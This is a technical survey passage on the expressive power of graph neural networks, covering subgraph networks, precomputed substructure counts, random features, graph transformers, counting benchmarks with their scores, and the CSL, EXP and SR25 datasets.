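*Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Peltonen, Bilgi and Atasu, 2026) gives formulas for the computational requirements of these designs. The table evaluates these formulas for a graph of 1,000 nodes with average degree 4, assuming each cut-out has 20 nodes. The last row is a direct count of a 3-GNN's node sets and their neighbours.

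| Network | Vectors stored | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Subgraph network, one marked node | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| I²-GNN | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| PPGN | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 3-GNN with all neighbours | 166 million | 500 billion |

Subgraph networks' memory advantage over PPGN depends on the subgraphs staying small. In a dense graph, the subgraph around a node can include nearly every other node, and memory use then approaches PPGN's.

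One can also mark larger tuples of nodes or run a stronger network on each copy. Yan and colleagues proved that a network with the power of $m$-WL, for $m\geq2$, can count any connected pattern of up to $m+k$ nodes when $k$ nodes are marked. The combination is never more powerful than $(m+k)$-WL, but it takes much less computation when run on small subgraphs.

Local Relational Pooling, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper on substructures, gives the nodes in each neighbourhood an order, applies a network that is sensitive to that order, and averages the results over all possible orders. This takes 6 evaluations for each three-node neighbourhood in the hexagon and the two triangles, and 40,320 for a neighbourhood of eight nodes.

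Tahmasebi, Lim and Jegelka (2020), in *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks*, avoid the orderings by using recursion. Their network removes a node from its neighbourhood, marks the nodes that were adjacent to it, and repeats the procedure in the remaining subgraph. With enough levels and large enough neighbourhoods, it can count both induced and non-induced copies of any connected pattern. On sparse graphs the neighbourhoods shrink quickly, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

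### Supplying the counts as input

A conventional program can count patterns exactly before the network runs. *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting* (Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Graph Substructure Network, which uses this approach for patterns that the designer chooses. For each node, the program records how many copies of each pattern contain it, with a separate count for each role the node can have. For a three-node path, it counts copies with the node in the middle separately from copies with the node at an end. Ordinary message passing then uses these counts as extra features. A second version records counts for edges and is at least as powerful.

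A network can gain power from a program that counts a chosen list of patterns around each node and adds the counts to the node's starting features. If the list includes triangles, each node of two separate triangles starts with a 1 and each node of a hexagon with a 0, so the network can tell the two graphs apart. When the program counts subgraphs, any connected pattern except a star makes the network strictly stronger than 1-WL. Four-clique counts let it distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which 3-WL cannot do. The network still isn't stronger than 3-WL in general, because the program counts only the patterns on its list.

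The features do not depend on how the nodes are numbered, so the network stays invariant. Counting a pattern of $k$ nodes by brute force in a graph of $n$ nodes can take on the order of $n^k$ steps, but Bouritsas and colleagues measured far shorter times on real graphs. The counting runs only once per graph, and each layer then takes about as much computation as a GIN layer.

Jin and colleagues compared subgraph counts with homomorphism counts as features. They give two graphs that 1-WL can't distinguish and that each contain two five-cycles. The number of five-cycles therefore doesn't separate them, but the number of homomorphisms from the five-cycle does. For another pair, the reverse holds. Giving the network all three homomorphism counts in the formula for the number of five-cycles separates both pairs. It also lets the network recover the number of tailed triangles and triangles. Computing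 all three takes asymptotically no longer than counting five-cycles, because the fastest general way to count a pattern is to compute the homomorphism counts in its formula first.

Precomputed features change what a counting benchmark measures. Suppose the task is to predict the number of triangles in a graph, and each node's features already include the number of triangles it belongs to. The network only has to add these numbers and divide by 3, so an error near zero shows that the counting program was correct and that the network can do this arithmetic. Similarly, given the three homomorphism counts, the network only has to fit the formula's three coefficients to count five-cycles, which linear regression can do. The score would be informative for a pattern whose count is not determined by the supplied counts.

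The same caution applies to less obvious features. Yan and colleagues' own network, ESC-GNN, precomputes the distances and degrees around every edge, attaches them to the edge, and runs message passing once. The surroundings of an edge in the hexagon, including its endpoints, contain four nodes in a path, while those of an edge in a triangle contain only three nodes. The precomputed features therefore differ before message passing begins, even though they don't include an explicit triangle count.

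### Node identifiers and random features

Giving every node a different number breaks the tie with the least computation, since the layers need no more than before. If messages carry these identifiers, a node can compare its neighbours with its neighbours' neighbours and find the triangles it belongs to. However, the hexagon's six nodes can be numbered in 720 ways, and the network is not guaranteed to give the same answer for all of them. Drawing the identifiers at random guarantees only that the average output over many draws does not depend on the original numbering.

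In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) studied how much power identifiers add when a network must be invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer for every choice of distinct identifiers. The networks they consider answer a yes-or-no question about a node. If the functions inside such a network are continuous, and it outputs a positive number for yes and a negative number for no, identifiers add no power.

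The hexagon and the triangle illustrate why. Suppose such a network answers whether a node lies in a triangle.

1. Give the triangle's nodes the identifiers $a,b,c$. The output at each node is positive.
2. Go round the hexagon and write $a,b,c,a,b,c$. Each node now has the same identifier and the same neighbouring identifiers as its counterpart in the triangle, so its output is the same positive number.
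3. Change the six values very slightly so that they all differ. Since the network is continuous, the outputs stay positive.
4. The hexagon now has distinct identifiers and no triangle, but the network answers yes.

Networks used in practice are built from continuous functions, so a network that uses identifiers to find triangles must be wrong for some choices of identifiers. Those choices may be rare, so random identifiers can still work with high probability. This limit doesn't apply to discontinuous functions, because they can test whether two identifiers are exactly equal. Soeteman and colleagues proved that with arbitrary functions and summed messages, invariant networks can compute every property that depends only on a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance.

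Peltonen and colleagues use randomness to estimate a specific quantity and not to name the nodes. Their layer, DIAL, gives each node $v$ a random value $z_v$ of $+1$ or $-1$, passes these values along the edges three times, and multiplies the result at each node by the node's original value. The values of different nodes are independent and average to zero, so

$$\mathbb E\big[z_v(A^3z)_v\big]=\sum_u (A^3)_{vu}\,\mathbb E[z_vz_u]=(A^3)_{vv}.$$

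The contributions from other nodes cancel on average, leaving the number of three-step walks from $v$ back to itself, which is twice the number of triangles containing $v$.

A single draw is very noisy. By their variance formula, averaging $r$ draws estimates the number of triangles at a node with variance $4.5/r$ in the two triangles, where the true value is 1, and $5.5/r$ in the hexagon, where it is 0. The standard deviation is more than 2 with one draw and about 0.2 with 100. Running time grows only in proportion to the number of edges and draws. In cycle-counting tasks, DIAL's errors are well below those of plain message passing but above those of PPGN and I²-GNN. Random identifiers without such a structure can make results worse. In a comparison on molecules that Peltonen and colleagues reproduce, GIN with random identifiers did worse than GIN alone.

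### Graph transformers

A transformer updates each node from all the others, weighting them by a learned similarity called attention. Without information about the edges, it receives only the multiset of node features, so it cannot distinguish between featureless graphs with the same number of nodes. This makes it weaker than message passing. Graph transformers therefore add a positional encoding, a set of numbers describing where a node is in the graph or how two nodes are related.

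*Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses random-walk probabilities. Let $M$ be the adjacency matrix with each row divided by the node's degree, so that $(M^s)_{ij}$ is the probability that a random walk from $i$ is at $j$ after $s$ steps. The encoding of the pair $(i,j)$ lists these probabilities for $s=0,1,2,\dots$ up to some limit. After three steps, a walk in a triangle is back at its start with probability $\frac14$. In a hexagon the probability is 0, because every return takes an even number of steps. The encoding therefore separates the graphs before the transformer processes it.

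With encodings of this kind, Ma and colleagues' transformer is stronger than 1-WL but cannot exceed 3-WL. They conclude that the encoding, rather than the architecture, limits its power. When they added encodings from an I²-GNN, the transformer separated some graphs that 3-WL cannot distinguish. Full attention handles all $n^2$ pairs of nodes. Linear attention needs less computation but is only as powerful as message passing with one extra node joined to all the others. This extra node does not help with the hexagon because it affects all six nodes equally.

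The architecture can still lose information that the encoding contains. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention averages its inputs and, like the mean, cannot distinguish $\{a,b\}$ from $\{a,a,b,b\}$. Standard transformers also rescale every vector to a fixed length between layers, which removes magnitudes that could have recorded a count. Ma and colleagues replaced this step with one that can learn to keep the length. They also passed the probabilities through sine and cosine functions of increasing frequency, which enlarges small differences that would otherwise tend to have little effect on a trained network's output, though it adds no information about the graph. The transformer then separated more pairs in their tests.

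A transformer's score on triangle counting needs to be interpreted as carefully as the score of a network given precomputed counts. In a graph where every node has degree $d$, the three-step return probability at a node is exactly $2/d^3$ times the number of triangles containing that node.

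## Counting tasks on random graphs

Chen and colleagues supplemented their 2020 theorems with an experiment to see how trained networks perform. They generated small random graphs, counted five patterns in each with an exact program, and trained networks to predict the counts. Later benchmarks use different patterns and scoring but the same design.

### The 2020 benchmark

Chen and colleagues made two datasets of 5,000 graphs each. The first contains Erdős-Rényi graphs with 10 nodes, in which each of the 45 possible edges appears independently with probability 0.3. On average, a graph has 13.5 edges and $\binom{10}{3}\cdot0.3^3=3.24$ triangles.

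Each graph in the second dataset starts as a random regular graph of one of four kinds, chosen at random (10 nodes of degree 6, 15 of degree 6, 20 of degree 5, or 30 of degree 5). A program then deletes as many edges as the graph has nodes. The deletion makes the graphs irregular, which matters because message passing cannot distinguish regular graphs of equal size and degree.

The networks had to predict the subgraph count of three-leaf stars and the induced-subgraph counts of triangles, tailed triangles, chordal cycles and coloured triangles. A chordal cycle is a four-node cycle with one diagonal. For the coloured triangles, even-numbered nodes are red and odd-numbered nodes are blue, and the count includes only triangles with the right colours. The true counts come from an algorithm by Shervashidze and colleagues.

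Each dataset splits into 1,500 training graphs, 1,000 validation graphs and 2,500 test graphs. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted count $\hat y$ and the true count $y$. The score is

$$\text{normalised squared error}=\frac{\text{mean of }(\hat y-y)^2\text{ over the test graphs}}{\text{variance of }y\text{ over the dataset}}.$$

A perfect network scores 0, and one that always guesses the average count scores about 1. A score of 0.3 means the predictions account for 70% of the variance.

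Chen and colleagues trained each network five times from different random weights and reported the best and median runs. The table gives the best runs. Deep LRP is the multi-layer form of their own Local Relational Pooling, and 2-IGN is the order-2 invariant graph network, which can distinguish the same pairs of graphs as message passing.

| Network | Triangles, Erdős-Rényi | Triangles, random regular | Three-leaf stars, Erdős-Rényi | Three-leaf stars, random regular |
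|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.68 | 1.82 | 0.44 | 2.63 |
| GIN | 0.123 | 0.47 | $1.6\times10^{-4}$ | $3.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| 2-IGN | 0.098 | 0.26 | $5.4\times10^{-4}$ | 0.012 |
| PPGN | $5.1\times10^{-8}$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-5}$ | $8.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Deep LRP | $2.8\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-6}$ |

Multiplying a score by the variance and taking the square root gives the typical error in copies of the pattern. On the Erdős-Rényi graphs, this error is 0.22 stars for GIN and 11.6 for GCN. This fits the theory, since the number of stars depends only on the node degrees, which GIN's sums preserve and GCN's averaging largely discards. For triangles, the typical error is 0.95 for GIN and 0.0006 for PPGN. Only PPGN and Deep LRP come close to counting triangles accurately, and they are also the only models here that can count them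 in theory. On the second dataset, GCN did worse than always guessing the average.

The best run shows what some set of weights can achieve, which is what the theory addresses. Someone who trains a network once should expect a result closer to the median. For 2-IGN counting triangles in Erdős-Rényi graphs, the best run scored 0.098 and the median run 0.985, so at least three of the five runs learned almost nothing.

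PPGN's results for coloured triangles show a similar gap. Its best run scored $2.6\times10^{-5}$ on the Erdős-Rényi graphs and 0.43 on the second dataset. The architecture can count every three-node pattern, with or without colours, so the failure on the second dataset must come from the training.

The results for the two remaining patterns are harder to interpret, because the published variances do not fit induced counts. The variance of each count in these Erdős-Rényi graphs can be calculated exactly:

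| Pattern | Calculated, subgraph count | Calculated, induced count | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Three-leaf star | 318 | not used | 311 |
| Tailed triangle | 570 | 69 | 608 |
| Chordal cycle | 31 | 10 | 86 |

The tailed-triangle labels look like subgraph counts, and the chordal-cycle labels match neither subgraph counts nor induced subgraph counts. PPGN's best scores on these patterns, 0.007 and 0.021, are therefore weak evidence about induced counting. No network with the power of 3-WL can count induced four-node patterns.

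### How GIN gets most of the way to a count it cannot compute

GIN provably cannot count triangles, yet its score of 0.123 means that it accounts for about 88% of the variance in the number of triangles. It can do this because random graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles. A 10-node graph with $m$ randomly placed edges has on average

$$120\cdot\frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{45\cdot44\cdot43}$$

triangles, which is 1.0 for 10 edges and 5.8 for 17. Predicting this average from the number of edges alone gives a normalised squared error of 0.27.

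Three-node paths provide further information, and message passing can count those too. Let $X_e$ be 1 if the possible edge $e$ is present and 0 if not, and write $X_e=p+Y_e$ with $p=0.3$, so that $Y_e$ is the deviation from the average. Three possible edges $1,2,3$ that would form a triangle contribute

$$X_1X_2X_3=p^3+p^2(Y_1+Y_2+Y_3)+p(Y_1Y_2+Y_1Y_3+Y_2Y_3)+Y_1Y_2Y_3.$$

Summing this over all 120 possible triangles gives the triangle count. Terms that involve different sets of edges are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The single-edge terms contribute 4.90 to the total variance, the two-edge terms 1.43 and the three-edge terms 1.11.

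The number of edges $m$ determines the sum of the single-edge terms. Together with the number of three-node paths $P$, it also determines the sum of the two-edge terms. Dropping the three-edge terms leaves the estimate

$$\hat T=3.24-0.72\,m+0.3\,P,$$

which a network can compute from the node degrees after one layer. Its normalised squared error is $1.11/7.44=0.149$.

| Information used | Normalised squared error |
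|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Number of edges | 0.27 |
| Numbers of edges and three-node paths | 0.149 |
| Whatever GIN's best run uses | 0.123 |

GIN can do slightly better than this formula because it can also use other properties, such as the degrees of adjacent nodes. Its score is therefore about what one would expect from a network that detects no triangles but uses the degrees well.

The shortcut is even more accurate on larger graphs. At 100 nodes and the same edge probability, the corresponding formula has a normalised squared error of 0.018.

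### Removing the shortcut

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, object that most counting tests use datasets not designed to measure expressivity. A network that cannot identify a pattern may learn a correlated property instead and look more capable than it is. They suggest using difficult graphs, like those in their benchmark, BREC, which is covered in a later section.

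A dataset of regular graphs would distinguish GIN from PPGN on triangle counting. If every graph had 20 nodes of degree 5, with no edges deleted, GIN would return the same number for all of them, and its normalised squared error could not fall noticeably below 1. PPGN could still count the triangles.

The second dataset of Chen and colleagues partly removes the correlations between simple graph features and substructure counts. After the deletions, all graphs from the same combination of size and degree have the same number of edges (20, 30, 30 and 45 for the four combinations). The number of edges therefore helps to identify a graph's combination but doesn't distinguish graphs within it. The degrees vary a little, because the deletions hit some nodes more than others. GIN's error on triangles is nearly four times as high on this dataset as on the Erdős-Rényi graphs, while PPGN's remains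 negligible. This is what one would expect if GIN relies on such correlations and PPGN does not.

Stronger networks need to be tested on harder graphs. For a network with the power of 3-WL, the equivalent test would use strongly regular graphs with the same parameters and a pattern whose count varies among them. For example, the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph contain different numbers of four-cliques. Networks too weak to distinguish such graphs provably fail, so training is informative only for networks that could succeed.

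### Counts at each node

Later versions require a count at every node as well as a total for the graph. *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I²-GNNs* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines the count at a node as the number of copies of the substructure that include it or, for paths, the number that start there. The node-level task is harder because the total can be computed from the node counts, but not the reverse.

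Subgraph networks that mark one node can count cycles through that node only up to length four. An earlier paper claimed that one such network, ID-GNN, can count cycles of any length through the marked node, but Huang and colleagues found that the proof relies on counting closed walks, which may repeat nodes, as cycles. For example, a walk that steps along an edge, goes round a triangle and steps back has five steps and returns to its start, but it is not a five-cycle.

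Most of these papers use the same dataset, which Zhang and colleagues credit to the 2022 paper on GNN-AK, a network that runs message passing on the surroundings of each node. The patterns to be counted include cycles, tailed triangles, chordal cycles and four-cliques. The usual score is now the mean absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the true counts, and papers such as those on I²-GNN, N²-GNN and 2-DRFWL (a network that imitates 2-FWL on pairs of nearby nodes) treat an error below 0.01 as success.

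These scores are on a different scale from those from 2020. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square error. A normalised absolute error of 0.01 then corresponds to a normalised squared error of about $1.6\times10^{-4}$, which is GIN's score on three-leaf stars. GIN's 0.123 on triangles would become a normalised absolute error of about 0.28.

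Zhang and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They built four networks, each with five of the same GIN-style layers and about 315,000 weights, and trained them for 1,200 epochs. They averaged four runs at the last epoch, so the scores do not depend on selecting the best run. Yu, Zeng and Ye later added their own network in *FloydNet* (2026). Each cell of the table gives the error for the whole graph, then the error at individual nodes.

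| Pattern | Message passing | Subgraph network | Local 2-GNN | Local 2-FGNN | FloydNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.358 / 0.600 | 0.010 / 0.003 | 0.008 / 0.002 | 0.003 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Four-cycle | 0.208 / 0.413 | 0.020 / 0.005 | 0.011 / 0.005 | 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Five-cycle | 0.188 / 0.300 | 0.024 / 0.092 | 0.017 / 0.010 | 0.010 / 0.012 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| Six-cycle | 0.146 / 0.207 | 0.046 / 0.082 | 0.034 / 0.023 | 0.020 / 0.021 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
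| Four-cycle with a chord | 0.261 / 0.318 | 0.007 / 0.050 | 0.007 / 0.004 | 0.003 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Five-cycle with a chord | 0.205 / 0.237 | 0.027 / 0.073 | 0.016 / 0.015 | 0.010 / 0.014 | 0.001 / 0.000 |

The subgraph network's node-level errors closely match the theory. The network can count triangles and four-cycles through a node, where its errors are 0.003 and 0.005, but not the other four patterns, where its errors are between 0.050 and 0.092. Its edge-level errors jump in the same way, from 0.003 for four-cycles to 0.090 for five-cycles. For whole graphs, it can count all six patterns, and its errors show no such jump.

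The usual threshold for success, an error below 0.01, does not match the theory for six-cycles. Both local networks can in theory count six-cycles, for whole graphs and at each node, but their errors are between 0.020 and 0.034.

### Eight homomorphism counts

Zhang and colleagues designed a second task to test their theory more directly. The networks must predict homomorphism counts, which allow several pattern nodes to map to the same graph node. They chose eight patterns so that message passing can count none of them, the subgraph network three, Local 2-GNN six and Local 2-FGNN all eight. Three of the patterns require a total for the graph, two a count at each node and three a count for each pair of nodes.

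An asterisk marks a pattern that the network provably cannot count.

| Pattern | Subgraph network | Local 2-GNN | Local 2-FGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (graph) | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 2 (graph) | 0.015* | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 3 (graph) | 0.012* | 0.010* | 0.004 |
| 4 (node) | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 5 (node) | 0.058* | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 6 (pair) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 7 (pair) | 0.058* | 0.006 | 0.007 |
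| 8 (pair) | 0.048* | 0.008* | 0.008 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance correlates with their predictions. That is fair for the subgraph network at the level of nodes and pairs, where its errors are more than ten times as high on the patterns it cannot count as on those it can. For whole graphs, its errors barely differ, at 0.011 on the pattern it can count and 0.012 and 0.015 on the two it cannot.

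Local 2-GNN cannot count pattern 8 and Local 2-FGNN can, yet both have an error of 0.008, below the usual threshold of 0.01. There are graphs on which Local 2-GNN must miscount the pattern, but random sampling evidently produces too few of them to affect the average error. An error below 0.01 therefore does not show that an architecture can count a pattern, and the six-cycle results show that a larger error does not rule it out.

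### FloydNet

FloydNet has the lowest errors in both comparisons: at most 0.001 on every pattern. Its name comes from the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest route between every two nodes by repeatedly checking whether a detour through a third node is shorter. FloydNet stores a vector $R_{ik}$ for every ordered pair of nodes and updates it using every possible third node $j$, which Yu and colleagues call a pivot. Each pivot supplies a key and a value:

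$$\kappa_{ijk}=K_1R_{ij}+K_2R_{jk},\qquad \nu_{ijk}=V_1R_{ij}+V_2R_{jk}.$$

The matrices $K_1,K_2,V_1,V_2$ contain trainable weights. A query $q_{ik}$, computed from $R_{ik}$, determines how much each pivot matters, and the update is a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ijk}=\frac{\exp\big(q_{ik}\cdot\kappa_{ijk}/\sqrt d\big)}{\sum_{p}\exp\big(q_{ik}\cdot\kappa_{ipk}/\sqrt d\big)},\qquad \text{update}_{ik}=\sum_j\alpha_{ijk}\,\nu_{ijk},$$

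where $d$ is the length of the key. Without the weights $\alpha$, the additions would lose the information about which $R_{ij}$ belongs with which $R_{jk}$. The exponential preserves it, because the exponential of a sum is a product.

The hexagon and the two triangles show how this works. For two neighbours $i$ and $k$, call $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ the legs of pivot $j$. Suppose a pivot's value is the number of its legs that are edges, and each such leg doubles the pivot's weight before the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

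| Legs that are edges | Weight before scaling | Pivots in the two triangles | Pivots in the hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The weighted average is $(4\cdot2+2\cdot2\cdot1)/11\approx1.09$ in the two triangles and $(4\cdot2\cdot1)/10=0.8$ in the hexagon, so one layer separates the graphs. With equal weights, both averages would be $4/6$. Yu and colleagues prove that FloydNet cannot separate any two graphs that 3-WL fails to distinguish. Like PPGN, FloydNet takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer.

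The extra power of this design is only one possible reason for the low scores. FloydNet had 32 layers with vectors of length 128, so its attention matrices alone contained about 3.1 million weights, ten times as many as each rival had in total. It also had more training data on the whole-graph tasks. Yu and colleagues noticed that the network fitted the original training graphs perfectly but did less well on new ones, so they generated 50,000 training graphs, which reduced the test error from between 0.005 and 0.01 to nearly zero.

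On the original data, FloydNet was no better at the three whole-graph homomorphism counts than Local 2-FGNN, whose errors were between 0.003 and 0.005. FloydNet's advantage on these counts came from the additional training graphs, and nobody has reported how the smaller networks would score with the same 50,000. The node and pair results are a fairer comparison because FloydNet was not trained on the larger set for them, although it is still a larger network.

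### What an error of 0.01 means in whole counts

A count is a whole number, so a prediction that is off by less than 0.5 becomes exact after rounding. Whether an error of 0.01 is that small depends on how much the true counts vary. The variances published for the 2020 datasets give these figures:

| Pattern and dataset | Standard deviation | Average error at the 0.01 mark |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles, Erdős-Rényi | 2.7 | 0.03 |
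| Three-leaf stars, Erdős-Rényi | 17.6 | 0.18 |
| Tailed triangles, Erdős-Rényi | 24.7 | 0.25 |
| Tailed triangles, random regular | 38.4 | 0.38 |

The threshold is strict for triangles. If the average error is 0.03, at most about 5% of predictions can be off by 0.5 or more, so rounding gives the exact count for at least 95% of graphs. For tailed triangles in the second dataset, the same argument guarantees exact counts for only 23% of graphs. Once the standard deviation of the counts reaches 50, a network can meet the threshold even if every prediction is off by 0.5.

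A network can get a fairly low error on rare patterns by ignoring them. The Erdős-Rényi graphs contain 0.15 four-cliques on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52, so a network that always answers zero would have a normalised absolute error of about 0.29. That is well below the 0.8 that guessing the average would give for a normally distributed count. An error of 0.29 on this pattern would therefore not show that the network had learned anything, although it is still far above 0.01.

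The mark also becomes more lenient as graphs grow. Erdős-Rényi graphs with 100 nodes and the same edge probability have an average of 4,366 triangles, with a standard deviation of about 290, so a network could be off by nearly three triangles on average and still reach 0.01. The formula that uses only edges and three-node paths also improves with size, and at around 12,000 nodes it would meet the mark without any information about which paths close into triangles.

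## Small sets of look-alike graphs: CSL, EXP and SR25

On random graphs, a network can reach a low counting error by using features that merely correlate with the pattern. Three small datasets remove this shortcut. They consist of graphs that a particular Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot tell apart, so a network no stronger than that test has to guess. Wang and Zhang compare their sizes and difficulty:

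| Dataset | Graphs | Essentially different graphs | Nodes per graph | Test that fails | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 150 | 10 | 41 | 1-WL | name the class, out of ten | 10% |
| EXP | 1,200, in 600 pairs | 6 | 33 to 73 | 1-WL | decide between two labels | 50% |
| SR25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 3-WL | name the graph, out of fifteen | 6.67% |

### CSL: rings with skip links

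*Relational Pooling for Graph Representations* (Murphy et al., 2019) introduced circulant skip link (CSL) graphs as a case where GIN fails. A CSL graph has $M$ nodes in a ring, with each node linked to the next one and to the node $R$ places ahead of it, where $M$ and $R$ have no common factor. Every node therefore has four neighbours, one place and $R$ places away in each direction.

The smallest non-isomorphic CSL graphs with the same number of nodes have 11 nodes, one with $R=2$ and the other with $R=3$. With $R=2$, nodes 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle, and rotating it around the ring gives 11 triangles. With $R=3$ there are no triangles, because a triangle would need three steps of $\pm 1$ or $\pm 3$ that add up to 0 or $\pm 11$. Three odd numbers cannot add up to 0, and these steps cannot reach $\pm 11$ because their sum is between $-9$ and $9$.

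1-WL cannot detect this difference because both graphs are regular, with the same size and degree. Rotating the ring by one place also maps each graph onto itself, so even a much stronger invariant network can only distinguish one graph from the other, not the nodes within a graph.

The dataset uses rings of 41 nodes and the skip lengths 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 16. It leaves out the other lengths because they would repeat a graph. With $R=6$, for example, the skip links alone form a ring through all 41 nodes, and seven skips move 42 places, which is one place past the start. Renumbering the nodes along the skip links therefore turns the graph into the one with $R=7$. The lengths from 2 to 20 pair up in this way, except for 9, which pairs with itself, and this leaves ten classes. Each class contains 15 copies of one graph with different node numberings. (Some papers give 164 edges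 per graph, which counts each of the 82 edges in both directions.)

Murphy and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. GIN scored 10.0% in every fold. When they gave GIN random node identifiers, it averaged 37.6%, with scores between 10.0% and 53.3%.

Several later methods solve the task completely. *Reconstruction for Powerful Graph Representations* (2021) proves that deleting one node lets 1-WL separate any two CSL graphs of the same size. In the eleven-node example, deleting node 0 leaves four nodes of degree 3. These nodes form a path when $R=2$ and have no edges between them when $R=3$, so colour refinement separates the graphs in its second round.

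The numbers of closed walks of up to eight steps also separate all ten classes. With 41 nodes and $R=2$, a walk can take two single steps forwards and one skip back, returning to its start in three steps. With $R=3$ the corresponding walk takes four steps, and with $R=12$ the shortest such walk takes eight (five single steps and three skips, which together advance 41 nodes). 3-WL determines the closed-walk counts, and so do random-walk return probabilities, although the differences in return probability can be small. After eight steps, the probabilities for $R=9$ and $R=12$ differ by only 0.0017. In a comparison in *CondPSE* (2026), GIN reached its highest CSL accuracy with random-walk features.

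An invariant network gives all 15 copies of a graph the same output, so for such a network the dataset amounts to ten examples, each of which appears in both the training and test sets. Success may not require any training. *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a two-layer network that computes one number per graph and identifies all ten classes with any randomly drawn weights.

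### EXP: formulas that can or cannot be true

*The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) introduced EXP to test message passing with random node features. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the network must decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true.

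The formulas are lists of clauses such as "$x_0$ or $x_3$", all of which must hold. In the graph, each variable becomes two nodes, one for the variable and one for its negation, with an edge between them. Each clause becomes a node with edges to the terms it contains. Each node has a feature that marks it as a term or a clause.

The two graphs of a pair differ only in a part called the core. In the smallest core pair, both formulas have four variables and include the clauses

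$$(x_0\vee x_3)\wedge(\bar x_0\vee\bar x_3)\wedge(x_1\vee x_2)\wedge(\bar x_1\vee\bar x_2),$$

where $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and", and a bar means "not". These clauses force $x_0$ to differ from $x_3$, and $x_1$ from $x_2$. Each formula then adds four more clauses:

- The unsatisfiable formula adds $(\bar x_0\vee x_1)$, $(\bar x_1\vee x_2)$, $(\bar x_2\vee x_3)$ and $(\bar x_3\vee x_0)$. If $x_0$ is true, then so are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the last clause closes the circle. All four variables must be equal, which contradicts the first set of clauses.
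- The satisfiable formula adds $(\bar x_0\vee x_1)$, $(\bar x_1\vee x_0)$, $(x_2\vee\bar x_3)$ and $(x_3\vee\bar x_2)$. These only require $x_0=x_1$ and $x_2=x_3$, so making the first two variables true and the last two false works.

Each core has eight term nodes and eight clause nodes. In both cores, every term is adjacent to one term and two clauses, and every clause is adjacent to two terms, so 1-WL never refines the initial colours. Without the edges between variables and their negations, the unsatisfiable core is a single loop through all eight terms, while the satisfiable core is two loops through four terms each, similar to the hexagon and the two triangles.

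The other two core pairs use six and eight variables. For variety, Abboud and colleagues add the graph of the same random, satisfiable formula to both graphs in each pair. The added graph is planar and shares no nodes or edges with the core.

A message-passing network must give both graphs of a pair the same answer, so it is right about exactly one of them and scores 50%. 3-WL, which Abboud and colleagues call 2-WL because they use the folklore numbering, separates every pair. Their network that passes messages between all triples of nodes scored 99.7%, and message passing with random features scored between 96.6% and 98.0%. A network that keeps only connected triples needs less computation but scored 50%, because the cores differ in their disconnected triples.

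PPGN also scored 50%, even though it is as powerful as 3-WL. Abboud and colleagues suspect that it needed more training data. In *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, PPGN separated all 600 pairs with random weights and classified the test graphs perfectly after training, so the earlier failure came from the training or the set-up rather than a limit of the architecture.

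A variant called CEXP mixes hard and easy pairs. In 300 of the 600 pairs, Abboud and colleagues replaced the satisfiable graph with a copy of the unsatisfiable one with a few extra edges, which add terms to clauses and make the formula satisfiable. 1-WL can separate these altered pairs. A network whose features were all random reached 91% on the hard pairs but less than 60% on the altered ones, because its input no longer showed which nodes were terms and which were clauses. When only half of the features were random, the network classified both kinds perfectly.

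### SR25: fifteen strongly regular graphs

SR25 contains the 15 strongly regular graphs with parameters (25, 12, 5, 6). Each has 25 nodes of degree 12, neighbours have 5 common neighbours, and non-neighbours have 6. Because the graphs share these parameters, 3-WL cannot separate them. The table shows how many other nodes $w$ of each kind the equivalent test, 2-FWL, finds when it recolours a pair $(u,v)$:

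| Pair $(u,v)$ | $w$ next to both | next to $u$ only | next to $v$ only | next to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-neighbours | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| The same node twice | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The parameters fix every entry. In the first row, for example, the 12 neighbours of $u$ are $v$, five vertices that are also neighbours of $v$, and six others. All pairs of the same kind therefore receive the same new colour in all 15 graphs. Every graph has 25 pairs of the third kind and 300 ordered pairs of each of the others, so the final colour counts also match.

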